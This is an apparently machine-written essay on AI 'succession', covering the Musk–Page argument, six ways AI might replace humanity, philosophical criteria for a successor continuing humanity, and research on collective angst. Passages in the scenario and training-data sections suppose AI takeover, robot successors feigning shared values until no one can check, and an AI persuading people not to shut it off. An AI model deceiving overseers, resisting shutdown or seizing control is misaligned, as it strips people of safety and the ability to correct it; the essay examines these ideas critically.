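# Why people resist AI successors: identity, group feeling and the fear of being replaced

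## What it could mean for AI to replace humanity

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence could one day take the leading place in the world that humans now hold. Any kind of mind that took that place would be humanity's successor, whether humans lost it or gave it up. A small but well-connected group of technologists thinks this change would be good, or at least acceptable, a view now called successionism. Many other people find the prospect threatening or repellent.

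A famous argument about AI replacing humanity took place in July 2015 at Elon Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, between Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, describes it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page saw digital life as a welcome next stage in the evolution of the cosmos. He thought things would almost certainly turn out well if people gave digital minds their freedom instead of stopping or enslaving them. Musk kept asking how he could be so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything humans care about. At some point Page called him a "specieist", which Tegmark explains as someone who treats silicon-based life as inferior just because it isn't carbon-based.

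Other accounts differ over what Page hoped for. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article whose interviewees included two of the guests, reports that he predicted humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources until the best one won. Musk's own account is starker. In 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, Musk said Page answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

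In one account Page wants machines left free, in another he expects people to merge with them, and in Musk's he is indifferent to everybody's death. Musk's version deserves the least weight. He gave it almost eleven years after the party, in a suit that a jury later rejected (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It also suited the story he was telling the court, since he testified that the insult was the reason OpenAI exists (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

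The date is also uncertain. In Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as summarised by Fortune (2023), the quarrel happened at Musk's 2013 birthday party, and Musk soon afterwards urged a co-founder of DeepMind, a London AI lab, not to sell to Google. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. If Isaacson has the order right, the two men clashed over AI well before Napa, and they may have had the argument more than once.

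### Six outcomes under one word

Much of the confusion comes from the word "replace", which in everyday talk about AI usually concerns work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over some or most human tasks without upending the economic and geopolitical order, and treats human extinction under a separate doctrine. Here, replacement means AI taking over the places humans hold, whether or not humans die out. It matters whether AI takes over people's jobs, their control of the world, or their place among the living. Page and Musk were arguing about control and survival. At least six different outcomes fit this definition of replacement.

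| Case | Who dies | Who consents | How long it takes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conquest**: AI kills or overpowers humans | Everyone, or everyone in the way | Almost nobody | Possibly days, possibly years | AI, with whatever goals it happens to have |
| **Dwindling**: births fall and AIs fill the empty places | Nobody before their time | Each person to their own choice about children, nobody to the total | Centuries or millennia | AI, plus whatever culture the last humans pass on |
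| **Handover**: humans choose to give up control and die out | Nobody before their time, if the AIs keep their side | Everyone in principle; in practice, whoever decides | Centuries, if people simply have fewer children | AI that humans brought up to share their values |
| **Uploading**: humans copy their minds into machines | Human bodies; whether the people die is open to argument | Those who choose it | One person at a time | Memories and personalities, without the biology |
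| **Sidelining**: humans live on as a minority without control | Nobody need die | Possibly nobody | Quick or slow to arrive, then indefinite | Humans, in a world that AI runs |
| **Orphaned machines**: an unrelated disaster leaves only machines | Everyone | Nobody | As long as the disaster takes | Machines and the records they hold |

An AI could conquer humanity without hating it. Tegmark borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which kills people because it can use their atoms. The conquest wouldn't involve much of a war either. Tegmark points out that humans have wiped out eight of eleven elephant species without a coordinated effort. The conquerors might then build something impressive but worthless. In a story Tegmark adapts from the roboticist Hans Moravec, an AI from outer space covers the solar system with factories and antennas,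 and the last humans die consoled by the belief that it must be doing something magnificent. The antennas only rebroadcast the message that brought the AI there, like a chain letter between civilisations.

Some people could also help AI conquer humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) catalogues ways that everyone could be killed. In one scenario, some people want AI to replace humans as a "fresh start", free of human flaws, though their consent would hardly extend to everyone else.

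Humanity could dwindle without anyone intending it. Tegmark notes that populations that are educated, entertained and busy tend to have fewer children, as in Japan and Germany, and he thinks this could end the species in a few millennia even without interference from AI. A rough calculation suggests his estimate is cautious. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the last, eight billion people would shrink to under a thousand in forty generations, or about 1,200 years.

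Tegmark calls the handover outcome "descendants". Every human gets a charming robotic child who learns from them and adopts their values, while a worldwide one-child policy phases people out and the last humans die proud. Halving the population each generation would reduce it from eight billion to under a thousand in about 700 years. Tegmark himself points out that over the billions of years that follow, the descendants and the conquerors may do exactly the same things, with the only difference being how the last few generations of humans felt about it. The robot children could also be pretending to share human values until nobody is left to check. And a worldwide policy would bind people who would rather have human grandchildren, so "humans choose" would mean that some humans choose for the others.

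Some people hope to join the AIs by uploading their minds. Moravec wanted to discard the body and run a working copy of the brain as software, which could live in a virtual world or control a robot. More than a hundred people have had Alcor, an Arizona company, freeze their brains after death in the hope of something like this. But Tegmark reports that most AI researchers expect engineered AI to surpass humans before anyone learns to copy a brain, in which case people would be uploading themselves into a world that AIs already ran. Scott Alexander is just as doubtful about the merger that Page reportedly predicted. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he recalls that for about ten years teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

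Sidelining ranges from grim to fairly comfortable. In Tegmark's grim scenario, an AI keeps some people for the same reason zoos keep pandas. At the comfortable end, humans live in their own zones, richer and healthier than people are today but only dimly aware of what the minds outside are doing. In both cases, humans lose the role of setting and pursuing humanity's goals, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes as being in the driver's seat. Conquest can also end in sidelining, if the AI overpowers people and then lets them live.

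Orphaned machines are the one case in which AI displaces nobody. A war or a pandemic kills everyone, and the machines keep running. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk, records a hopeful version in which missions run by AI could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, preserving something even if humanity on Earth ends. The machines in this case have killed no one and stolen nothing, so anyone still troubled by the thought of them inheriting an empty planet must be troubled by something else.

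### Harm to people and the end of a species

Most of these cases mix two losses. The first is harm to living people, who die early or lose their freedom or property. The second is the end of the species, after which no more humans are born. Tegmark illustrates the difference by asking how much worse it would be if 100% of humans were killed instead of 90%. He says the tempting answer, "10% worse", leaves out all the descendants who would otherwise have lived, over perhaps billions of years.

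Conquest involves both losses, so it's a poor test of what people mind about replacement itself. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than humans, and have hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would fight them, and he explains this without appealing to species, on the grounds that killing people and seizing what they own violates their rights. Dwindling is the harder case because the species ends without anyone doing anything to anyone else.

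Research on AI risk has tended to pass over this difference for a practical reason. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, explain that they focus on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that human survival matters. That agreement holds firmly for conquest, but it is much less clear that it extends to a peaceful decline over a thousand years or a future full of uploaded people.

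"Human extinction" also has two meanings. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a polemic against successionists, complains that writers such as Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord use "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any later beings who descend from us and have the right capacities, such as consciousness. By that definition, our whole species could disappear without human extinction having happened. The essay treats this as a trick, which seems unfair, since many ordinary people would count their remote descendants as human even if they looked very different. But the warning is useful, because two people can both say they oppose human extinction and want opposite things.

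### Who counts as "us"

Psychologists call the people or beings someone counts as "us" an in-group, and those counted as "them" an out-group. Where someone draws the boundary depends on the situation. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose online movement wants AI developed as fast as possible, said in a podcast interview quoted by Truthdig that people have a genetically based preference for their in-groups, starting with family and widening through tribe and nation to "team human". He sees no reason for the widening to stop at humanity.

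Moral concern, by contrast, means giving weight to a being's interests for that being's own sake. People can feel it for an out-group. Someone who would never regard a pig as one of "us" may still think that its pain matters. Similarly, a person could have moral concern for an artificial mind (an AI system that has, or is supposed to have, experiences or interests of its own) and still not want it to inherit the Earth.

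Page's insult could mean either. Tegmark explains that a specieist treats digital beings as inferior, which sounds like a failure of moral concern. Metz and colleagues define the word as a person who *favours* humans over digital life, which could describe anyone with an in-group. Musk has happily admitted to favouring humans, but none of the accounts of that night shows whether he also thinks a digital mind's suffering would count for nothing.

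### Transhumanists, posthumanists and successionists

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) sorts the people who look forward to such a future into camps. Transhumanists want humans to live much longer, think better and eventually upload their minds, and they hope some version of humanity will continue. Posthumanists want humanity to give rise to descendants who move beyond it altogether. Successionists think AI is humanity's rightful heir, and some are content for humans to disappear.

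Although the camps overlap, and one person can move between them in a single evening, the camps differ on the six cases. A transhumanist who hopes to be uploaded has good reason to fear conquest. A successionist may accept handover or dwindling calmly, and the most extreme may not much mind conquest if the conquerors are good enough. Not all successionists go that far. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some, such as Daniel Faggella, who argues for a "worthy successor", explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

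Musk is an awkward defender of humanity. Roytburg reports that he told the court that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aims at "AI-human symbiosis". But people who choose to merge with a machine have at least agreed to it, and they expect to still exist afterwards, so Truthdig goes too far in concluding that Musk and Page disagree only about what should replace us.

### Machine heirs since 1863

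The idea predates computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper under the title "Darwin among the Machines". He wrote that humans were creating their own successors and would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. In the terms used above this is sidelining, and Butler allowed that people might be better off for it. He then called for every machine to be destroyed. It's hard to tell how much of this was a joke, but he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people have destroyed their machines for fear of being supplanted.

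In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec describes the intelligent machines that people fear will replace them as the offspring of human minds. They will work for us for a while, he writes, and then seek their own fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He also argues in the book for uploading, which would give people a way to avoid that end. In an article the following year, quoted by Truthdig, he announced, "cheerfully" by his own account, that humanity had at most a century left, and he suggested ways to speed up the process. The economist Robin Hanson later used the phrase "mind children" in his own argument.

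Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, asked in a 1994 *Scientific American* article whether robots would inherit the Earth. He answered that they would, but that they would be our children. Minsky expected people to replace their own bodies and brains piece by piece, so these "children" would partly be ourselves. The inheritance he described therefore looks more like uploading than like humanity fading away, as Moravec described.

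For a long time the view had no settled name. In 2017 Tegmark called Page's position "digital utopianism". Truthdig calls the view "pro-extinctionism", and a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, summarised in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, used the phrase in that title. From 2022, Verdon's movement, effective accelerationism, brought the idea to a larger audience. By 2026 "successionist" had caught on, though Vox described it as a relatively new term that not every sympathiser used.

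It is unclear how many people hold this view. The Journal essay calls it a niche position with influential believers. Vox denies that it is fringe, and points to staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI who attended an invitation-only symposium on the subject in New York. But attending doesn't show that someone holds the view, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool.

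## When a successor would count as continuing humanity

Moravec and Minsky called intelligent machines our children. If they were right, a world run by machines could be part of human history rather than what came after it. To judge whether they were right, we need to know what must survive for humanity to continue.

Humanity might end before the last *Homo sapiens* dies, although the obvious view is that it lasts as long as the species. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which the species survives but, she suspects, most people would say humanity was over. In the first, a catastrophe leaves too few people, perhaps one man and one woman, to ever rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can make art or discover anything. In the third, everyone on Earth lives a wretched life, perhaps under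 a global tyranny. The third case is the least convincing, since people who suffer terribly are still people, and it would be strange to tell the inmates of a prison camp that humanity had already ended. The virus case is stronger because it removes most of what people value about being human while leaving every human body alive.

Bostrom and Ord count later beings with the right capacities as part of humanity, whatever their bodies are like. Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so machines that could do everything humans do still wouldn't qualify. She includes bodies because people feel kinship with their own kind. It may not matter from a cosmic point of view which species writes symphonies, but it matters to us. This argument can only persuade people who feel that kinship, and Bostrom writes that a change into something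 no longer biologically human might be very desirable.

### Six criteria and five hard cases

These definitions bundle together several things that could make a successor a continuation of humanity. At least six are worth separating:

- Biological descent: an unbroken chain of reproduction links the successor to people alive today.
- Causal descent: humans made the successor, or made whatever made it.
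- Shared values: the successor cares, for their own sake, about most of what humans care about, or about things that human values could have grown into.
- Shared culture and memory: the successor keeps up human knowledge, art and history, and treats them as its own past.
- Continuity of individual minds: some of the successors remember human lives as their own, with beliefs, aims and characters that grew out of those lives.
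- Recognition: people alive today would accept the successor as theirs if they knew the facts about it.

Causal descent is too weak a test on its own, because anything humans make, including plastic, would pass it. So anyone who calls AIs our literal descendants, as Robin Hanson does, needs to say what else they inherit. Recognition has a different weakness, because it depends on who does the recognising. Psychologists can measure how strongly people feel that their group continues through time, but people might feel this about a successor that had fooled them, so the definition requires them to know the facts.

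Five cases show where the criteria differ. The first is an uploaded person. The second is an AI that learned from nearly everything people have written but wants something no human would want, such as Bostrom's paper clips. The third is a group of extraterrestrials who find the Earth empty and come to cherish its libraries. The fourth is a population of biological humans descended from us through five million years of ordinary births. The fifth is an AI raised by a human family as one of its own.

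| Criterion | Uploaded person | Text-trained AI with alien goals | Extraterrestrials who cherish our libraries | Humans in five million years | AI brought up in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological descent** | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Causal descent** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Shared values** | Yes, at first | No | Some, perhaps | Unknown | Yes, if the upbringing works |
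| **Shared culture and memory** | Yes | Has the knowledge, without the attachment | Have the attachment, but to someone else's past | Probably very little | Yes |
| **Continuity of individual minds** | Yes, if a copy can carry on a life | No | No | No | No |
| **Recognition** | People would disagree | Unlikely | Gratitude more than kinship | Probably | By the family, and by some others |

Some of these verdicts are guesses, especially in the bottom row, but the uploaded person and the distant humans would get nearly opposite results even if a few were wrong. The upload remembers her childhood, loves the same people and laughs at the same jokes, so she fails only on biology. The distant humans may pass on little besides biology. Five million years is nearly as long as the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so these people could differ from us about as much as we differ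 from an ancient ape.

Evolved descendants are also a difficult case for Finneron-Burns. She points out that people who study existential risk would probably see nothing bad in *Homo sapiens* evolving into another species of *Homo*. Yet her own definition includes only our species, so on a strict reading it excludes these descendants as well as robots. Many people would probably still count these descendants as continuing humanity. One reason may be that parents in each generation would recognise their children as their own, even if the first and last generations would terrify each other. A human family that brought up an AI could recognise it in the same way, at least in the first generation.

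The extraterrestrials are the only successors in the table that humans had no part in making. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest that human knowledge and skills could be our gift to visitors who arrived after we had gone. Receiving that gift wouldn't make the visitors human. A modern scholar may love Sumerian poetry and know it better than most Sumerians did, and that is good for the Sumerians, but she isn't a Sumerian. Still, it would be odd to prefer the paper-clip AI to these visitors just because we had built it.

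### Parfit's argument, from a person to a species

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about whether a later being is strictly the same as an earlier one. *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* (Parfit, 1976) relies on cases of fission, in which one person becomes two. Suppose surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a new body, and both patients wake with her memories, character and plans. She can't be both of them, since she was one person, and there is no reason to say she is one rather than the other. So, strictly speaking, she no longer exists. But if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that she had survived. It would be bizarre if she died only because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that what she had reason to care about was preserved even though, strictly speaking, she no longer existed.

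The remaining relation is the one Parfit called R. It consists of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of those links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being five. Relation R can't always coincide with identity, because R comes in degrees and can link one person to two, while identity is all or nothing and can only link one to one.

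Parfit's work on personal identity bears directly on uploading. In the "Branch-Line Case", a machine makes a replica of someone, who then lives on beside it for a while. Parfit (1987), in *A response*, held that the original's death would then be about as good as ordinary survival, because someone with the same memories and character would go on. Many people would find little comfort in that when dying. In Parfit's view, they are hoping for something that never existed. Parfit (2007), in *Is personal identity what matters?*, argued that a person's existence over time consists only of physical and psychological continuities, with no soul or further fact behind them. If he is right, an upload could have everything worth wanting in survival. Someone who thinks that survival needs a living brain will still say that the upload is only a copy of a person who has died.

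This argument seems to apply even more easily to a species, since hardly anyone believes that a species has a soul. Suppose people settle Mars, and the populations on Mars and Earth gradually diverge until they can't interbreed. Neither has the better claim to be the original species, so strictly speaking *Homo sapiens* may have come to an end. But the split has killed nobody, and every tradition is still taught to somebody's children. There would be nothing to mourn, so strict identity of species can't be what matters about humanity's survival.

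For humanity, the nearest equivalent of relation R is the way each generation hands on its languages, skills and stories to the next. The philosopher Johann Frick, whose example Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines humans who live in separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that anyone came before. The species survives, he says, but a lot of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. His humans are like a man who wakes every morning with no memories. On this account, continuing humanity would also be a matter of degree. We are strongly connected to our grandparents and faintly connected to the first farmers, while people five million years from now would be connected to us only through a long chain of shorter connections.

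But the comparison fails for two reasons. Parfit was trying to explain when it makes sense for a person to look forward to a holiday or dread an operation, and only individual people, not humanity as a whole, have that kind of concern. People also want different things from the future, so there isn't a single relation that humanity as a whole has reason to care about.

The other difficulty is that the cause of the continuity seems to matter for a group, though Parfit denied that it matters for a person. He thought relation R would matter just as much whatever produced it, whether a normal brain or a freakish machine. Suppose that, by coincidence, a planet in another galaxy has produced an exact copy of human civilisation, including its own *Hamlet*. If the cause made no difference for a group either, humanity would continue there even if everyone on Earth died tomorrow. Yet nothing on that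 planet would have come from us, and its people would never have heard of us, so it's hard to see them as our continuation.

What happens to a species can also differ from what happens to its members. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, describes a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but all its members live on in a posthuman form. In ordinary history, every individual dies but humanity continues, so the survival of individual minds can't be a requirement for humanity to continue. At most, it's one way for humanity to continue, and a much better one for the people who survive.

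### What people need from those who come after them

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, asked how much the lives of people now alive depend on others living later. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses the word "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death.

Scheffler starts with a scenario in which you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks that very few people would be indifferent to this just because they wouldn't be there to see it, and that many of their projects would stop seeming worth the effort. Cancer researchers keep working even though they know a cure may come long after they die, but they might well stop if they learned that everyone else would die soon after them.

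The asteroid also kills your family and friends, however, so grief for them could explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to an infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but no new people will be born. In the novel people become apathetic, and even sex loses so much of its appeal that the government opens national porn shops to keep up interest.

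Scheffler thinks James is broadly right. His version of the prediction, the "afterlife conjecture", is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them. He concludes that we are less selfish than we might think. Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and we don't treat that as a catastrophe. If an infertile world would be one, then in some respects the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival.

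Scheffler imagines robots programmed to care for the last generation, to answer the objection that people in the infertile world would mainly fear a miserable old age with no one to look after them. He finds it incredible that such care would let people contemplate the end of humanity calmly. If he's right, AI that merely kept us comfortable until the end wouldn't be an adequate successor, however well it did so.

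Scheffler concedes that he is speculating about how people would react, and a bestselling novel is weak evidence for his conjecture. He also allows for exceptions, such as friendship and relief from severe pain, which he expects would still matter. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning could hold up well in both scenarios. And even if people did lose heart, they might be making a mistake. Scheffler imagines a historian who gives up his research on Bulgarian military history because humanity is about to end. Even if the conjecture is right about how the historian would feel, it doesn't settle whether his work has become less valuable, though Scheffler is tempted to think it has.

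Scheffler discusses nonhuman successors only in a footnote. He thinks that if humans were about to disappear, the sudden emergence of a new species of nonhuman persons on Earth might offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. But he doubts that it would seem as good as the survival of our own species. Part of the reason is that people want what he calls a personalised relation to the future. They like to think of the future as a party they had to leave early, where some of the guests still remember them, rather than as a room full of strangers.

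Scheffler's doubt applies much more strongly to extraterrestrials who appear out of nowhere, and so are bound to be strangers, than to an AI raised in a family alongside your grandchildren. That AI wouldn't be a stranger. It might have listened to your stories and might miss you when you died. In this one respect it even has an advantage over biological humans five million years from now, who won't remember anyone alive today.

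The timing also helps the AI. Scheffler notes that people aren't upset to learn that the universe will end in billions of years. They need humanity to last long after their deaths, but not forever. The projects of people alive today therefore depend a great deal on who takes over in the next few centuries, and hardly at all on what our descendants evolve into long afterwards.

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, turns Scheffler's conjecture into an argument for building successors. He reasons that a collective afterlife helps to make our present lives meaningful, that we have reason to pursue whatever makes such an afterlife more likely, and that artificial offspring could provide it more reliably than biological children because they would be hardier. To provide it, they would have to perceive and deal with the world much as humans do and share a similar framework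 of values. He thinks a bond like that between parent and child might help but probably isn't essential.

Danaher reaches this conclusion partly by redefining the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings", where Scheffler had written about humans. Whether such beings can stand in for humans is the point in dispute, and Scheffler says explicitly that the survival of humanity matters to us over and above the survival of our values. Danaher may still be right, but someone who shares Scheffler's reaction to the infertile world need not accept Danaher's conclusion.

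Whether a successor counts as continuing humanity also depends on the project it would carry on. Cancer research needs bodies that get cancer. Danaher wants artificial offspring to be well protected from human diseases, which would leave the oncologist with no patients. Nobody would have cancer any more, but her work would have become unnecessary without succeeding. A novelist needs readers, and these could be machines or extraterrestrials as long as the book means something to them. Traditions are harder to continue. Someone who has spent her life keeping a religion or a minority language alive wants people to go on practising or speaking it and to pass it on, so a perfect archive wouldn't be enough. Those who care about a nation or a people need successors who count as members, and the group would decide whether to admit a machine. Of the five hard cases, the uploaded person and the AI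 brought up in a family could sustain the most projects. The text-trained AI with alien goals could sustain almost none, even though it would know more about all of them than anyone else.

### Choosing which human traits to pass on

Lavazza and Vilaça consider how to choose the traits of artificial successors in a scenario where climate change or an incurable virus is slowly killing off humanity and there is time to prepare. They regard extinction as a tragedy and propose the successors as a way to save part of what would otherwise be lost.

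Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot called Klara to learn to imitate her seriously ill daughter, so that it can replace the girl if she dies. They imagine humanoid robots that copy particular people in a similar way. Each robot would store many of its original's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and its designers would infer the person's character from how they had lived. Other robots would not copy any individual. They would start with knowledge of the present world and typical human experiences, perhaps borrowed from outstanding people.

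All the robots would also share certain traits, which Lavazza and Vilaça expect to include rationality, a dislike of harming others, and a tendency to appreciate what humans appreciate. The aim is a society like ours with as few of its flaws as possible.

The next problem is whom to copy, since there couldn't be billions of these robots. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young, and whether to leave out criminals. If a rich inner life matters most, they suggest choosing artists, or old people who have been through a lot. They also see the appeal of copying moral heroes, but doubt that a population of kind and submissive Klaras would make the best society, because people sometimes need to be tough with one another.

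They don't expect humanity to agree on any of this by voting, so they would have a machine-learning algorithm choose. It would search the human record, as neutrally as possible, for the traits that best express the value of life on Earth and that would help the successors survive. People could vote on whether to trust the algorithm, though not on its results.

This shifts the disagreement to how the algorithm is trained, without resolving it. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training it to favour traits such as non-violence and helpfulness, but whoever sets up the training has then already made much of the choice. A samurai or a Spartan would have favoured different traits. Lavazza and Vilaça also count imperfection and unpredictability among the most typical human characteristics, and it's unclear how much of either would remain after this training. Successors who shared only our best values might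 be better company than we are, but they would resemble the people they were meant to continue less and less as their makers improved them.

A deeper worry is that robot successors might not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way humans are, but argue that they would still preserve part of the value of a human world, since they could behave morally and add to knowledge. The robots might even restart life from chemicals and steer evolution back towards something like human beings.

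*AI Successors Worth Creating?* casts doubt on how much this would be worth. Its example is extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, writing novels or playing brilliant chess without being aware of any of it. Presumably very few of us would want those years. A planet of such sleepwalkers might have libraries full of new books that nobody had ever enjoyed. This seems right, and it applies to Scheffler's projects too, because a novelist who hopes for future readers wants someone to be moved by the book. But unconscious robots could still be valuable, as a seed bank is, if they might later restart human life.

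The six criteria don't include consciousness, which is perhaps a fault. An unconscious copy of a woman could have her memories and values in the thin sense of stored information that guides what it does. According to the commentary, it could even be psychologically continuous with her if mental states are purely functional. Anyone who thinks human life is valuable mainly because someone experiences it will want to add consciousness as a condition, but nobody has a reliable test for it in machines.

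### Whether the human spirit survives in training data

Some people require much less of a successor. Vox reports that at drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if humans didn't survive. He reasoned that people had trained the AIs on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

A language model easily meets the criterion of causal descent, and it goes some way towards sharing our culture. It learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of human writing, and to do that well it has to absorb a great deal about how people argue, joke and grieve. A library only stores writing, but a model can also explain a poem to a child or write a new one in the same style.

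But an AI can know what people value without valuing it, just as a con artist can understand trust and exploit it. The AI with alien goals could have read every surviving love letter and use what it learned only to persuade humans not to switch it off. Training on human text helps a system predict human concerns and may lead it to adopt some of them, but the text alone doesn't guarantee this. Companies then train their models further by rewarding some kinds of behaviour over others, which can change what the models pursue. If the claim is meant to cover AIs in general, it has to cover the paper-clip maker too, and then "the human spirit" means little more than human vocabulary.

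Lavazza and Vilaça make the same claim more carefully. They suggest that even a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might be a "super-successor", since humans had created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants, some good and some bad. The commentary replies that this is unlikely in the usual disaster scenarios, in which people build an AI purely as a tool and it pursues a goal they gave it in a way they never intended. There is little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor. The Cain comparison is also weak because Cain's children were human whatever he had done to Abel, whereas the AI's claim to be our heir depends entirely on what it took from us, and it might have taken only what helped it destroy us.

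Text is also an uneven record of humanity. Most people who have ever lived left no writing, and whatever survives of what they knew about raising children or getting through a winter does so because people showed it to each other. The link between AIs and human writing could also weaken quickly. The first AIs learned from that writing, but later ones might learn mostly from other AIs or from their own experience. If each generation of AIs lasted a year or two, they could drift as far from us in a few centuries as a biological lineage does over a far longer time.

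The researcher's claim would be much more plausible for an AI that kept looking after human things when it was free to stop and nobody was left to ask it to continue. The extraterrestrials in the library meet that standard without any human training.

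## Why groups of people fear being replaced

A successor that met most of these criteria might still frighten people, even those who didn't expect it to hurt them. Humanity's dwindling would harm no living person, yet many people hate the thought of it. Psychologists have studied similar reactions in nations, language communities and ethnic majorities, whose members can worry about the group's future even when they are not in danger themselves.

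### Why people mind what happens to their group

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people get part of their identity and self-worth from the groups they belong to. *I am us*, a paper on racial identity and academic achievement, illustrates this by noting that people's self-esteem rises when fellow members succeed, and that they can feel guilty about wrongs that other members committed without them. A loss for the group can therefore feel like a personal loss.

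The theory grew out of experiments with schoolboys in Bristol. Tajfel told the boys that he had grouped them by their taste in abstract paintings, though he had assigned them at random. Each boy then divided money between other boys without knowing who they were. The boys tended to favour their own group, and they often gave it less money than they could have if that put it further ahead of the other group. The groups had no history of conflict, and none of the boys could gain personally from how he divided the money.

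If people care this much about relative position, they may object to being sidelined even when it makes them richer. People also object to changes that benefit them when they misjudge their own interests. *If you rise, I fall*, a study of why advantaged groups oppose equality, describes white Americans who believed that university diversity policies hurt them, although the policies benefited both white and non-white applicants.

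Intergroup threat theory, developed by Walter Stephan, Cookie White Stephan and their colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of threat that people perceive from other groups. Realistic threats are expected losses of safety, resources or power, while symbolic threats are expected losses of the group's values, way of life or sense of what makes it distinct. A translator who thinks AI will take her job feels a realistic threat, and a poet who thinks machine-written verse will make human poetry pointless feels a symbolic one. Because the theory is about perceived threats, it applies whether or not the danger is real.

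Symbolic threat helps to explain why a harmless replacement could upset people, since a language or a religion can vanish while everyone who grew up with it is alive and well. But it's only part of the explanation, because losing power is a realistic threat. People who were sidelined but kept comfortable would therefore face both kinds of threat.

### Groups that move through time

People can only worry about their group's future if they think of the group as lasting. In *Perceived collective continuity*, Sani, Bowe and colleagues (2007) studied the feeling that one's group is a single thing moving through time. In two studies in different countries, they found that this feeling has two main parts, and they built a questionnaire to measure it. Cultural continuity is the sense that the group's norms and traditions persist. Historical continuity is the sense that the different periods and events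 in its history are connected. Someone might feel that England has kept hardly any of its old customs but still see the Civil War and today's Parliament as parts of one story.

Parfit asked what would have to continue for survival to matter, whereas Sani and colleagues asked what people feel. A person can feel strongly connected to ancestors who would not have understood her. That feeling seems worth having. Simić, Sacchi and Perugini (2025) link it to well-being and group-based self-esteem, and think it unsurprising that people work so hard to make their groups last.

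According to *The presence of the past*, a review of work on national and ethnic identity, the need for this continuity is in itself a reason to identify with a group. People find continuity more easily in groups they see as stable and unchangeable. Humanity should seem like such a group, because most people think of being human as something you are born into and can't leave. That could make a successor without a human body especially hard to accept, but this is a guess, because the studies in the review were about nations and ethnic groups.

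Jetten and Wohl (2012), in *The past as a determinant of the present*, propose that continuity with the past gives people confidence in their group's future, so they feel less need to defend its identity. They told English participants either that England's past and present were continuous or that there had been a break, then measured their worry about the future and their opposition to immigration. If the proposal holds for humanity, people should find a successor less alarming when it seems continuous with human history. That may be part of the appeal of Moravec's talk of "children".

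### Worry about whether the group will survive

Psychologists call this worry collective angst. It differs from fear, which is a response to an immediate danger. Stefaniak and Wohl (2021) explain in *In time, we will simply disappear* that collective angst is about what may happen later and pushes people to protect the group. They cite Québécois support for independence from Canada as an example of what it can lead to.

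Michael Wohl, a psychologist at Carleton University in Canada, tested the idea with Nyla Branscombe and Stephen Reysen in four studies published in 2010. In the first, some participants considered their group's physical extinction, others considered its symbolic extinction, and a control group considered neither. Both threats produced collective angst, so people could feel it without imagining anyone dying. Stefaniak and Wohl add that the 2010 work found no matching rise in fear or anger.

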